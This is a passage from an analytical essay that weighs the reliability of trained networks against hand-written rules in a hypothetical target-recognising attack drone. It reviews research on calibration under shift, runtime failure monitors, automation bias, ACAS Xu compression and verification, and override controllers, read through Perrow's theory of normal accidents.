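Temperature scaling helps less as the damage gets worse because its parameter, T, is fixed. Developers choose T using pictures like the training images, and the weapon applies the same value in snow. On an advertising dataset, calibration under shift was slightly worse with scaling than without it. Ensembles did best on most tests, and five networks gave most of the benefit of ten. But every method's confidence estimates got worse as the shift grew, and good calibration on familiar data usually did not carry over to unfamiliar data. Most of the networks trained on handwritten digits also gave confident answers about images that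 were not digits, and an experimental US Air Force target recogniser was later confidently wrong in a similar way.

Artificial blur may not represent a real change of scene or sensor well. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, used real changes, such as new medical scanners, new locations for wildlife cameras and different ways of staining tissue. They trained 420 models for eight tasks. Ensembles again improved calibration, and so did starting from a foundation model, a large network trained on a broad collection of images. Combining the two gave the best results. Several newer methods designed for distribution shift did not clearly beat simpler ones.

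For single networks, the most effective remedy was to mix a few unrelated images, such as pictures of textures, into the set used to adjust the scores. But Roschewitz and colleagues found that improving calibration under shift often made it worse on familiar data. In a weapon, a network whose confidence scores are suitably low in snow could have scores that are too low in summer, and so reject vehicles it has identified correctly. The developers would have to decide which season mattered more, or find another way to detect snow.

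### Disagreement and unfamiliar inputs

Disagreement between the members of an ensemble can provide a second kind of warning. If two recognisers give different labels, at least one is wrong. But this check cannot reveal the errors they share. In the earlier example, each recogniser was wrong 5 per cent of the time and both were wrong together 3.1 per cent of the time, so for 62 per cent of each one's false identifications, the other would give the same wrong label.

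People's reports can fail in the same way. In the opinion article *We Shot the Wrong People*, former US Army Ranger platoon leader Ramos (2026) describes a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and two Rangers were wounded in the resulting attack on the wrong location. He opposes letting machines make such decisions, but thinks software that flagged contradictions between the sensor feeds might have changed the outcome.

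Other monitors are designed to detect the conditions in which a network is likely to fail. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) divides them into three kinds, which the drone can illustrate.

| What the monitor checks | Example on the drone | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Whether conditions are within the limits the designers set | A written rule stops the attack if the camera's downward angle exceeds 30° | Failures within the limits |
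| Whether the input resembles the training data | A program measures how far the picture's features lie from those of the training images | Errors on familiar-looking pictures |
| Whether this particular network is likely to be wrong | A second model learns which internal patterns or outputs accompany errors | Errors unlike those it learned from |

Shaya's proposed check on the radar's viewing angle belongs in the first row. It is easy to understand, but it needs a measurable quantity that predicts failure, and nobody has one for "an unusual kind of barn". Monitors in the second row don't need one, but an unfamiliar picture is only a rough sign of an error, because a network can classify some strange pictures correctly and misclassify some ordinary ones.

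Dario and colleagues tested monitors on a network that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. False alarms offset gains in safety, and a monitor that did well on normal images performed worse on corrupted ones, where warnings are most needed. Runways are also an easier case than a battlefield in one respect, because nobody is trying to disguise them.

Object detectors are also hard to monitor because they can fail by reporting nothing. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) proposes a monitor for detectors that miss people. The monitor uses a separate foundation model because the detector's internal signals may look normal when it has missed someone. The approach is sensible, but it helps only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes, and developers of an infrared seeker would have to measure how often they do.

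### When most alarms are false

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports better results for FAME, a monitor for a driving system. In 100 difficult scenarios, the driving system's network failed 31 times without the system giving any sign of trouble, and FAME detected 29 of these silent failures. It raised no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios. In one case, glare made the network miss a pedestrian for 12 frames in a row. FAME tracks objects over time, so it detected that a nearby pedestrian had vanished without leaving the area.

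A monitor that looks for sudden changes can catch errors that come and go, but it would miss a tractor that the network misclassifies with a score of 0.93 in every frame.

The result is also weaker evidence of a low false-alarm rate than it seems. A monitor that raised false alarms in 3 per cent of normal scenarios would still have about a 5 per cent chance of raising none in 100 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048), so the true rate could be nearly 3 per cent. The table shows the expected results for 10,000 attacks if the true rate is 1 per cent and the monitor catches 29 of every 31 failures.

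| How often the network fails | Failures | Failures caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 in 100, as in the difficult scenarios | 3,100 | 2,900 | 69 | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 94 | 99 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 9 | 100 | 9% |

The monitor is equally good in every row, but a smaller share of its alarms are real as the network improves, because there are fewer failures to find and just as many normal attacks that can set it off. If the network fails once in 1,000 attacks, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.1 per cent for even half of the alarms to be real. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a monitor meets that threshold, testers would need about 3,000 normal runs with no false alarms.

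Whether this is a serious problem depends on who responds to the alarm. If the drone breaks off automatically, then in the bottom row about 100 valid attacks are lost to prevent nine wrong ones, and many commanders might accept that. If the alarm goes to an operator with eight seconds to decide, the operator will have learned that ten alarms in eleven are false and may override a real one.

Snow makes the operator's habit of dismissing alarms more dangerous. The network starts failing in 31 attacks out of 100, and nearly every alarm is real, but the operator formed the habit over months when almost all of them were false.

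A headquarters that sees the alarms from all its drones can detect a change that no single alarm would prove. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, 100 drones should produce about one alarm in total. If 30 of them raise alarms on the first snowy morning, something has clearly changed, and headquarters could ground the rest. Because the drones share the same weights, one drone's trouble is good evidence about the others. Grounding them would not save the first targets, and it depends on the drones reporting their alarms before they explode or lose contact.

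### Whether explanations help people catch errors

If an alarm leaves the operator unsure, the display could show why the network assigned its label. Developers often do this with feature attribution, which highlights the parts of an input that most influenced the output. An operator might reject the label "vehicle" if the highlighted pixels showed a hedge.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested whether explanations improve decisions in this way. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school entrance test. They chose the questions so that the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person. Earlier studies had found that explanations helped, but in them the AI alone usually outscored the person and the AI together, so people would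 have done better if they had always followed its answers.

Some workers saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. On the beer reviews, people working alone got 82 per cent right and the AI got 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence got 89 per cent right, and those who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer got 88 per cent. Explanations, including those written by a human expert, did not significantly improve overall performance on any task.

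The average combines two opposite effects. When the AI was right, explanations of its recommended answer tended to help, because people accepted its advice more often. When it was wrong, the explanations made people less accurate on the beer reviews and the logic questions. On the book reviews they improved accuracy by 5 per cent, perhaps because most of the AI's mistakes there were easy to spot. The team also tried arguing for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. This made people less inclined to follow it blindly, but did not significantly improve their final accuracy.

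The AI's confidence scores were quite useful for finding its errors in this experiment. For each kind of review, the less confident half of its 50 recommendations contained seven of its eight errors. But the team had adjusted the scores using similar reviews, and there was no distribution shift. Even under these conditions, 18 of the 25 less confident recommendations were right. People also had time to think, spending around 17 seconds on a review and a minute on a logic question, and they learned after each answer whether it was right. The experiment is therefore closer to a supervised engagement than to a final dive. Text may also differ from infrared images in ways that make the task easier or harder.

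Explanations of a network's output may also fail to show an engineer, before the weapon is fielded, that the network relies on a bad cue. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to rely on cues they had planted in images, then tested three kinds of explanation: feature attribution, measures of how much a named concept influences the network, and lists of the most influential training images. None reliably revealed a planted cue to a user who did not already know what to look for, especially when the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attribution also sometimes pointed to a cue that the network did not use.

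The second failure could waste engineers' time, but the first is more worrying for target recognition, because somebody might not think to look for a cue like the ground texture in Shaya's radar images. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective after all, and proposes a way to compare different kinds on this task. The dispute is about diagnosis by specialists with weeks to spare, and neither paper gives a reason to expect that an operator could find an unknown cue during an attack.

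### Reliance on AI in an aircraft identification task

The tests closest to a military identification task use aircraft. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as wing-tip shape, practised five times, and then identified ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave a recommendation, and participants could change their first answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

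People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The predicted rate of switching after advice from an AI was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for people with some, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge encourages people to rely on AI too much.

Their data support the curve better than they support that explanation. Changing an answer can correct an error as well as introduce one, so the switching rate alone doesn't show whether people relied on the AI too much. In the practice rounds, participants were right only 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. People who cannot do the task have better reason to take advice than a trained crew would.

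Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy in 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. For this comparison they used the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check the AI's advice.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
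| Correct in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Predicted chance of switching when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and background in and attitudes towards AI, so the cadets' better practice scores do not fully explain the result. Their training might explain it, but the study cannot show this, because people who choose a military academy differ from the public in other ways and AI changed quickly in the three years between the two surveys.

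Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. That figure is probably misleading, because it seems to count cadets whose first answer already matched the advice as rejecting it when they didn't switch. The cadets' results cover 516 rounds, about as many as all their easier rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524), so the rounds in which they agreed from the start were apparently not excluded.

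The same problem affects the more encouraging figures. If a cadet's first answer was wrong and the AI gave the same answer, the cadet could not switch to it, so the round counted as a success. If people were as accurate in these rounds as in practice, wrong advice would have persuaded about 8.3 / 0.77 = 11 per cent of the cadets who started with the right answer, and 18.2 / 0.52 = 35 per cent of the members of the public who did. This estimate is rough because practice had no time limit, but the adjustment widens the gap between the groups.

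The cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they read that testing was still going on. Taking account of test results is sensible if the tests apply. But a recogniser that passed extensive tests in summer would carry the same description in snow, and the operators who paid most attention to that description could be the most easily misled.

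Kahn and colleagues call their study the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The participants were cadets, who are still students, and they faced no danger and had no other sensors to consult. The experiment tested whether people abandon a correct judgement of their own, but an operator watching a drone that has already chosen its target may never form one. It also did not test whether participants could catch an error that came without any advice.

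### Rule-based weapons were opaque too

Crews could rarely see how the older weapons worked internally either. The automated tracking and identification that US Patriot missile crews relied on in 2003 was opaque to them even though engineers had programmed it rather than trained it. A correct output also does not guarantee a correct decision. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Aegis combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected the reading and shot the aircraft down.

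An operator watching an eight-second dive has no time to read code, so it makes little difference to them whether the software was written by programmers or trained. A display showing "vehicle" is no more helpful when a warm van has passed three written tests than when a network has scored a tractor 0.93. None of the experiments on operators compared the two kinds of software, so they cannot show that people catch fewer errors when a recogniser is trained.

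When an operator has five minutes, written software has an advantage if its designers make it display the measured length, heat difference and shape. The operator could then catch the false range reading from the earlier example before the attack. With a trained recogniser, designers can still display the range next to the network's score. They can also write a check that rejects a sudden jump in range, whichever recogniser the drone carries. These measures protect against the rangefinder's errors but not against errors that begin with the picture.

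Monitors for those errors often have to be trained. Dario and colleagues explain that engineers can't easily write safety rules about the values of a network's neurons, so many monitors learn statistical patterns that accompany failure. A learned monitor has its own training images and threshold, and retraining the recogniser may change the patterns the monitor depends on. The monitor can then miss errors it used to catch, or stop correct attacks, even though nobody has edited it.

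A mismatch between a learned monitor and the recogniser it checks is a component interaction that comes with the trained recogniser, and it is more specific to learned components than the crew's inability to see inside the weapon. Written monitors can also go out of date, but an engineer can read which quantity each one checks. To measure how much harm this mismatch causes, testers would have to run the recogniser and monitor together on the same winter footage after each update and count the recogniser's errors that the monitor misses.

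## Do trained networks remove complexity from weapon software?

A learned monitor adds a component to a weapon, but a trained network can also remove components by replacing a large body of hand-written rules, which also interact. If the network has fewer unplanned interactions than the rules it replaces, it makes the weapon less complex in Perrow's sense.

### The case against hand-written rules

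The drone's three written tests for size, heat and shape are simpler than any recogniser an army would use, and engineers would soon add exceptions to them. One engineer might raise the heat margin from 4 degrees to 7 on sand after a summer of false alarms, and another might lower it to 2 at night because parked vehicles cool down. If nobody decides which margin applies on sand at night, the one used may depend on which line of code runs last. Twelve such yes-or-no conditions allow 2¹² = 4,096 combinations, and an engineer who understands every rule can still be surprised by some combinations.

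Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, whose logic engineers built up by hand over many years. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes that logic as effective but complicated and hard to modify.

A network has no list of exceptions, and its calculation has the same structure for every input. A small network with five inputs, six layers of 50 units and five outputs always needs 5 × 50 + 5 × 50 × 50 + 50 × 5 = 13,000 multiplications. Its running time is therefore almost constant, whereas a program with many branches and loops may take longest in the most crowded scene, when a late answer does the most harm.

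Replacing several programs with one network also removes the interfaces between them, where units, timing or thresholds can fail to match. This happened when the new infrared detector was used with a threshold chosen for the old one. A network that turns pictures directly into steering commands has no such threshold that must be updated when a detector is replaced.

### Compressing the ACAS Xu table

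The best-documented replacement of this kind is in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Every second, it takes as input the distance and direction to another aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are at the same height, and its own previous advisory. It then gives one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

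Engineers described how aircraft move and how bad collisions and needless turns are, rather than writing this advice as rules. A program then calculated a score for each piece of advice in each situation. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes a table of these scores covering 120 million situations, with five scores each. At four bytes per score, the table takes up 2.4 gigabytes, even after engineers had thinned out the original by a factor of 180. Older certified aircraft computers needed something smaller than about 120 megabytes.

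The team trained a network to copy the table. With a standard squared-error loss, the network matched the table's advice in only 72 to 74 per cent of the situations that called for a turn, because the best and second-best scores were often close. The team then increased the penalty whenever the network scored the best advice too low or any other advice too high, and the figure rose to between 90 and 94 per cent. The finished network took up 2.4 megabytes, a thousandth of the table's size. Its advice differed from the table's in about 2 per cent of all situations, or some 2.4 million.

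It was also 50 times slower than the table. To recover the speed, the team trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous pieces of advice and nine values of the time until the aircraft reach the same height. Only one network runs in any situation, and this version was 3 per cent faster than the table. But simulations of 10 million encounters showed that it gave worse advice at first.

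| Version | Near mid-air collisions per 10 million encounters | Encounters in which the advice reversed direction |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 1,472 | 2.7% |
| 45 networks, first attempt | 1,846 | 4.8% |
| Sudden penalty moved out of the networks | 1,564 | 4.4% |
| Networks retrained to allow for written adjustments | 1,451 | 3.1% |

The second attempt dealt with a penalty in the table for announcing "clear of conflict" too early. The penalty applied in a narrow band of situations and stopped abruptly at the edge. Networks fit smooth changes more easily than jumps, and trying to fit this jump also made their scores less accurate elsewhere. The team removed the penalty from the training data and used a written formula to add it to the networks' output.

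The last problem was an interaction between a learned component and a hand-written one. Engineers tune ACAS Xu with "online costs", small hand-written adjustments to the scores. One of them makes the system less likely to end a strong turn early. Suppose the table scores "clear" at 10 and "strong left" at 9. An online cost of 2 lowers "clear" to 8, so the aircraft keeps turning. A network trained to exaggerate the gap between the best score and the rest might score them 11 and 8. The same adjustment lowers "clear" to 9, which still beats 8, so the turn ends.

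The online costs and the networks both met their specifications, but the costs worked less well with the networks than they had with the table. Julian and colleagues identified the problem from the number of reversals and fixed it by retraining the networks to account for the costs. This is a documented case of the kind of interaction Perrow's theory requires, in a system that engineers adopted partly to make the software smaller. It did no harm because the team found it in simulation.

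The final networks had 21 fewer near-collisions than the table, but that difference could be due to chance, since a count of about 1,470 typically varies by about 38 in either direction. The networks were far smaller than the table and about as safe in these simulations.

### Proving a property for every input

Simulations test only some of a network's possible inputs. Formal verification tries to prove a statement about all the inputs in a region. Such a statement, called a property, has the form:

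for every input x in region A, the output N(x) satisfies condition B

For ACAS Xu, region A might contain every situation where an intruder is close, directly ahead and approaching, and condition B might be that "clear of conflict" never gets the best score. A program called a verifier looks for an input in A that breaks B. If it proves there is none, the property holds.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built a verifier and ran it on the 45 networks. Each network had 300 internal units that replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. With every unit fixed to one of these two cases, the network reduces to a set of linear equations, which standard methods can handle. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, a 91-digit number. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by splitting a unit into its two cases only when it has to. Often, once it had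 split about a tenth of the units, the limits on the units' values determined which case applied to the rest.

| Property, in shortened form | Networks checked | Held | Failed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear" stays on the good side of a fixed limit | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| Distant, much slower intruder: "clear" is never the worst advice | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
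| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear" (two versions) | 42 for each version | 84 in total | 0 | 0 |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Three other checks for consistent advice | 1 for each check | 3 in total | 0 | 0 |
| Large difference in height: never a strong turn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Large difference in height after "weak left": only "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

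Of the 171 checks, 130 succeeded, 36 found a counterexample and 5 ran out of time. The one failure after "weak left" was a real discrepancy between a network and the table, which simulations had also revealed, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 failures on "never the worst advice" led people to reconsider the property instead. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they may keep recommending a turn when the intruder is far away, and the developers judged this acceptable. That judgement may well be right, but it shows that the value of a proof depends on which property someone chose to check.

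The 41 proofs in the first row took nearly 110 hours of computing. The old table would have been easier to check because it returns the scores for the nearest stored situation, so a computer could test a property by going through all 120 million stored situations. Compression made the software a thousand times smaller but harder to predict in this respect.

Katz and colleagues also used the verifier to test how much they could change an input before the advice changed. At one of five chosen points, they proved that no change of up to 0.025 in any input (on the network's scale) altered the advice, but they found a change within 0.05 that did. At another point, the advice stayed the same for changes of up to 0.1. The margin at one point is therefore a poor guide to the margin at another. They acknowledge that rounding errors in the verifier's arithmetic could make a result wrong.

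### Correct advice and safe flight

All these properties concern a single piece of advice, but whether two aircraft collide depends on a series of advice and on how the aircraft respond. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked the networks and the aircraft's motion together. They generously assumed perfect sensors, turns that begin at once, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed. They worked backwards in time from positions where the aircraft were less than 500 feet apart to find every earlier situation from which the networks' advice would lead there.

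To keep the number of cases manageable, Bak and Tran rounded the positions, speeds and headings before giving them to the networks. The search usually found a collision in under a minute, and the aircraft also collided from the same starting positions when the inputs were not rounded. In one case, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turned it back. In another, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. These angles represent the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider the jump a strong candidate for the cause. If so, the fault came from the interaction between a convention in the written code and a network that had not learned to allow for it.

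Random simulation would be a poor way to find such cases. In batches of 1.5 million random encounters, it found an average of 17 collisions between aircraft at the same height, but only 0.07 between aircraft whose heights were converging, or about one in every 14 batches. However, Bak and Tran did not run their search on the original table, which might have failed in some of the same encounters. They show that the prototype was unsafe, which is less than the paper's title suggests.

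They did prove the rounded version safe when the aircraft's own speed was between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, which is close to or above the speed of sound. Few drones fly that fast. The method runs the network on every combination of rounded input values, so the size of the network does not matter, but it needs a small number of input variables. ACAS Xu has seven, while even a 30-by-30-pixel image has 900.

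### The networks that verifiers could handle in 2025 and 2026

Verifiers have improved greatly since 2017, and researchers compare them every year on a shared set of problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with standard file formats and hardware of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the next contest, in which the networks varied widely in size.

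| Networks | Weights and other parameters | What the verifier had to settle |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 each | The ten properties from 2017 |
| Small vision transformers | About 70,000 | Whether the label can change if each colour value changes by at most 1 on a scale of 255 |
| Image classifiers with 17 to 19 convolutional layers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Whether small changes to the pixels can change the label |
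| VGG16, an older image classifier | 138 million | Whether changes to between one pixel and all of them can change the label |

The winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the contest, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. It had about two minutes for each ACAS Xu problem, some of which originally took days. But only 18 problems concerned VGG16, so the total is weak evidence about networks of that size. The VGG16 problems date from 2022, and the ACAS Xu and transformer problems from 2023, so the contest's range of network sizes was not new in 2026.

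How much a verifier can prove also depends on how developers trained the network. The 2026 contest included networks trained to make proofs easier. One of them labelled 83.5 per cent of a standard set of small photographs correctly. For 66 per cent of the photographs, a verifier could prove that the label stayed correct when every colour value changed by up to 2 on the 255-point scale. A similar network labelled only 57.2 per cent correctly, and the verifier could prove that the label stayed correct under changes of up to 8 for 35.5 per cent. Networks with guarantees against larger changes currently make many more ordinary mistakes.

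Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 programs gave at least one wrong answer or claimed a counterexample without supplying a valid one. The winner did so once, and an unfinished program did so 955 times. A navy that relied on a proof would want a second verifier to confirm it.

### Why "recognises a tank" is not a property

The recogniser on a small drone may have only a few million weights, so its size no longer rules out verification. Stating what to prove is harder. Somebody would have to define region A in terms of pixel values so that it contained every image of a tank and no others. For ACAS Xu, "directly ahead" is a range of angles and "near" is a range of distances, but no range of brightness for pixel 412 corresponds to a tank. If engineers could write such a definition, they could use it as the recogniser instead of training one.

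Verifiers therefore prove only that small changes to an image people have already labelled will not change the network's label. This rules out some deliberate attacks, but the drone's next picture rarely differs from a labelled image by so little. If a warm vehicle shifts by one pixel against cool ground, the pixels along its edge may change by 50 levels out of 255, far outside a proof that covers changes of up to 2 levels.

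One set of problems in the 2026 contest used camera movements instead of changes to individual pixels. In one example, the camera moves a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance that a drone diving at 30 metres a second covers in a third of a millionth of a second.

Another approach replaces the missing definition with a second network. Ladner and colleagues include problems in which a generator network draws a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance, and another network estimates that distance using the picture. The verifier then handles only five inputs, the distance and four numbers that vary the scene. Engineers could build a generator of tank images in the same way. But the proof would cover only the tanks that the generator can draw, so if its training images contained no tanks under netting, the proof would not cover them.

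### End-to-end networks and missing checks

ACAS Xu kept clear boundaries between the sensors, the networks and the aircraft's controls. An end-to-end design removes such boundaries by training one network to turn sensor data into the final output. Bianchi and colleagues object to this design because it has no checks between stages.

They mention a translation system that rendered "good morning" as "attack them", which led to a man's arrest. The case is vivid but weak evidence for their argument, because an intermediate check catches only errors that produce something implausible at that point. Separate stages for grammar and vocabulary might have passed the same sentence, since "attack them" is grammatical.

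In the drone with hand-written software, the false range reading produces a calculated tank length of 3.6 metres, which can reveal that the range and the picture conflict. A network that converts the picture and range directly into fin movements never calculates a length, so its developers lose that chance to detect the conflict.

Losing the intermediate results matters more in a weapon than in a translator because people need some of them. An operator can approve a target only if the software presents one. An end-to-end network might steer a weapon towards a vehicle without producing a list of objects or a score for each, so its developers would have to add an output for the operator to approve. They would also have to show that this output describes what the steering responds to.

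A drop in the number of interfaces can also partly reflect how the system is described. Five separate programs have up to ten pairs that could affect one another. If developers merge them into one network, those pairs disappear from the diagram, but the range can still change how the network responds to the picture. The interaction between components has become an interaction between features inside the network, which is harder to inspect.

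### Evidence from automated driving

Carmakers have used both designs. Tesla's release notes for version 12 of its driver-assistance software claimed that a single end-to-end network had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. Outsiders cannot check what that count included or how much hand-written code stayed in the car. Some of the work may also have moved into programs that select video, label it and test each new version. Sculley's team at Google suggested in 2015 that a mature learned system might be at most 5 per cent machine-learning code, with the rest connecting that code to other software.

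Even an exact count of deleted lines of code would be poor evidence of safety. Self-driving cars' road records don't show which design is safer either, because companies with different designs also use different sensors, maps and roads, and some rely on a driver to step in.

Research comparisons are cleaner, though they cover narrower conditions. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a driving system trained as a whole but with separate stages for tracking, mapping and predicting how other road users would move. Including the prediction stages improved planning. This suggests that developers can train everything together without giving up intermediate results. Because joint training adjusts the first stage to improve the output of later ones, it should also reduce the mismatch that Wu's team found, where a better disparity network made the detectors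 worse.

But the stages in this design pass each other internal numbers as well as readable results. A display could show a correctly tracked pedestrian while the planner responded to something else in those numbers, so checking the display is weaker than checking a box that the planner has to use.

The comparison also relied on recorded drives, in which the planner's choices do not affect what happens next. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) questioned such tests in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* They found that a planner could score well on the same recordings by using mainly the car's own speed and movement and little camera data, because much of the driving was simple.

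*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared planners in a simulator that gave them the positions of other road users. Learned planners were better at predicting the path a human driver had taken, but a fairly simple rule-based planner drove better when the planner's choices affected what happened next. Newer learned planners may have closed the gap. The study is still evidence that good driving rules need not run to hundreds of thousands of lines, at least once something else has identified the objects on the road. It doesn't test recognition, where written rules are weakest.

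### A simple controller that can override the network

Engineers can also keep the network and limit what it can do. The computer scientist Lui Sha described such an arrangement, called Simplex, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It pairs a capable controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple backup that engineers can verify. Written logic switches between them and, unlike a monitor that only warns, can take control away from the capable controller.

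Suppose a drone must not cross a line beyond which there are friendly troops. The backup controller only brakes, at 5 metres per second squared. The switching logic runs ten times a second and repeats these steps:

1. Measure the distance to the line and the speed towards it.
2. Assume that the network will accelerate towards the line as hard as it can, also at 5 metres per second squared, until the next check.
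3. Work out whether the backup could still stop the drone in time after that.
4. If so, leave the network in control. If not, brake now.

At 30 metres a second, the drone could travel 30 × 0.1 + ½ × 5 × 0.1² = 3.0 metres before the next check and reach 30.5 metres a second. Braking from that speed takes 30.5² / (2 × 5) = 93.0 metres, so the logic must switch to braking about 96 metres from the line.

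This guarantees that the drone never crosses the line, whatever the network does, as long as it can stop in time at the start. At every check, either the drone will still be able to stop after another tenth of a second, or it begins braking while it can. Nobody needs to understand the network's weights, and developers can retrain it every night without repeating the proof, provided the drone itself stays the same. The safety layer tested on the X-62A relies on a similar separation between the network and the safety check.

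But the guarantee depends on the assumptions about the drone. If a tailwind or a heavier warhead reduces the braking to 4 metres per second squared, the drone needs about 119 metres to stop and overshoots by 23 metres. If jamming shifts its measured position by 200 metres, the logic may brake in the wrong place or not at all. Engineers can allow for known errors by switching earlier, but this keeps the drone further from legitimate targets.

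More importantly, the method works only for limits that the weapon can measure, such as distance, speed, height and time. It cannot enforce "do not attack a tractor", because the switch would have to identify tractors, which is the problem the network was trained to solve. The drone can safely break off an attack, but no verified rule can determine when it should. Override controllers can therefore contain a learned steering policy much better than a learned recogniser. They can still limit the harm from a recogniser by keeping the weapon inside an area where commanders expect no civilians.

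### When the safety device causes the accident

Perrow would have doubted that an override controller only makes a system safer. In *Normal Accidents* he warns that safety devices sometimes cause new accidents, and often merely allow managers to run a system faster or in worse weather. One of his examples is the Fermi reactor near Detroit. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that designers had added late, as a safety measure, came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

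ACAS Xu is a safety device, but the aircraft that it turned back into an intruder's path would have been safer without it. Bak and Tran point out that average collision rates can hide such cases. If a device prevents 100 collisions and causes five, there are 95 fewer overall and the average improves. But the five are new accidents, and nobody would look for them among aircraft that were already clear of each other.

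The drone's override could cause trouble in several ways. After braking, it might return control to a network that steers the drone straight back to the line, so that the drone hovers at the edge and becomes an easy target. Engineers can prevent this by returning control only when the drone is 150 metres from the line. Hard braking also tilts the camera, and the recogniser may not have been trained on images of vehicles from that angle. If two drones fly close together, the one behind may hit the one that brakes. A second safety rule can conflict with the first, for example if the drone has to climb to avoid a hill while a height limit requires it to descend.

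Commanders are also likely to respond as Perrow describes. Once a boundary rule works, they may send drones closer to their own troops than they otherwise would, and so lose some of the safety the rule provided.

These interactions differ from those inside a network because engineers can list most of them in advance. The switch has two states and a few measured inputs. Testers can force it to operate at every angle and speed in a simulator, and can train the network with the override running so that it learns from the situations the override creates. The override adds interactions, as Perrow warned, but one kind of harm no longer depends on what the network does. This trade-off is probably worthwhile when the override enforces a boundary on a map. It is less so when the override is a large collection of special cases, because it then reintroduces the rules with exceptions.

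### Code size, interfaces and predictability

People who disagree about whether networks simplify software are often measuring different things. Tesla's claim is about code size, while the case for end-to-end training is largely about the number of interfaces. Bianchi's team is concerned with predictability, or whether anyone can tell what the system will do and catch it when it goes wrong. For ACAS Xu, the answer differs on each measure.

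| Measure | Original table | Compressed version |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 600 million stored scores | About 500,000 stored weights |
| Parts and connections | One table and the written adjustments | 45 networks, code to choose between them, a separate penalty formula and the written adjustments |
| Predicting a single piece of advice | A computer can look up every stored situation | A verifier can settle most properties, and some proofs took days in 2017 |

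Perrow defines interactive complexity by interactions that people fail to foresee or understand, so predictability is the closest measure of it. His objection to counting components applies equally to counting lines of code. In his theory, interfaces matter only because unexpected interactions can occur there, so removing an interface reduces complexity only if it also removes those interactions.

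On that measure, a network can be the simpler choice for steering. Its inputs are few and have physical meaning, verifiers can check it for useful properties, and a written override can enforce the most important limits. It might well be easier to predict than a guidance program with decades of exceptions. The case for a network is much weaker in recognition. A computer can quickly run all 4,096 combinations of the twelve written exceptions and print the heat margin that applies in each, but no comparable list exists for a network that takes images as input.

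## What accident investigations show about rule-based and learned systems

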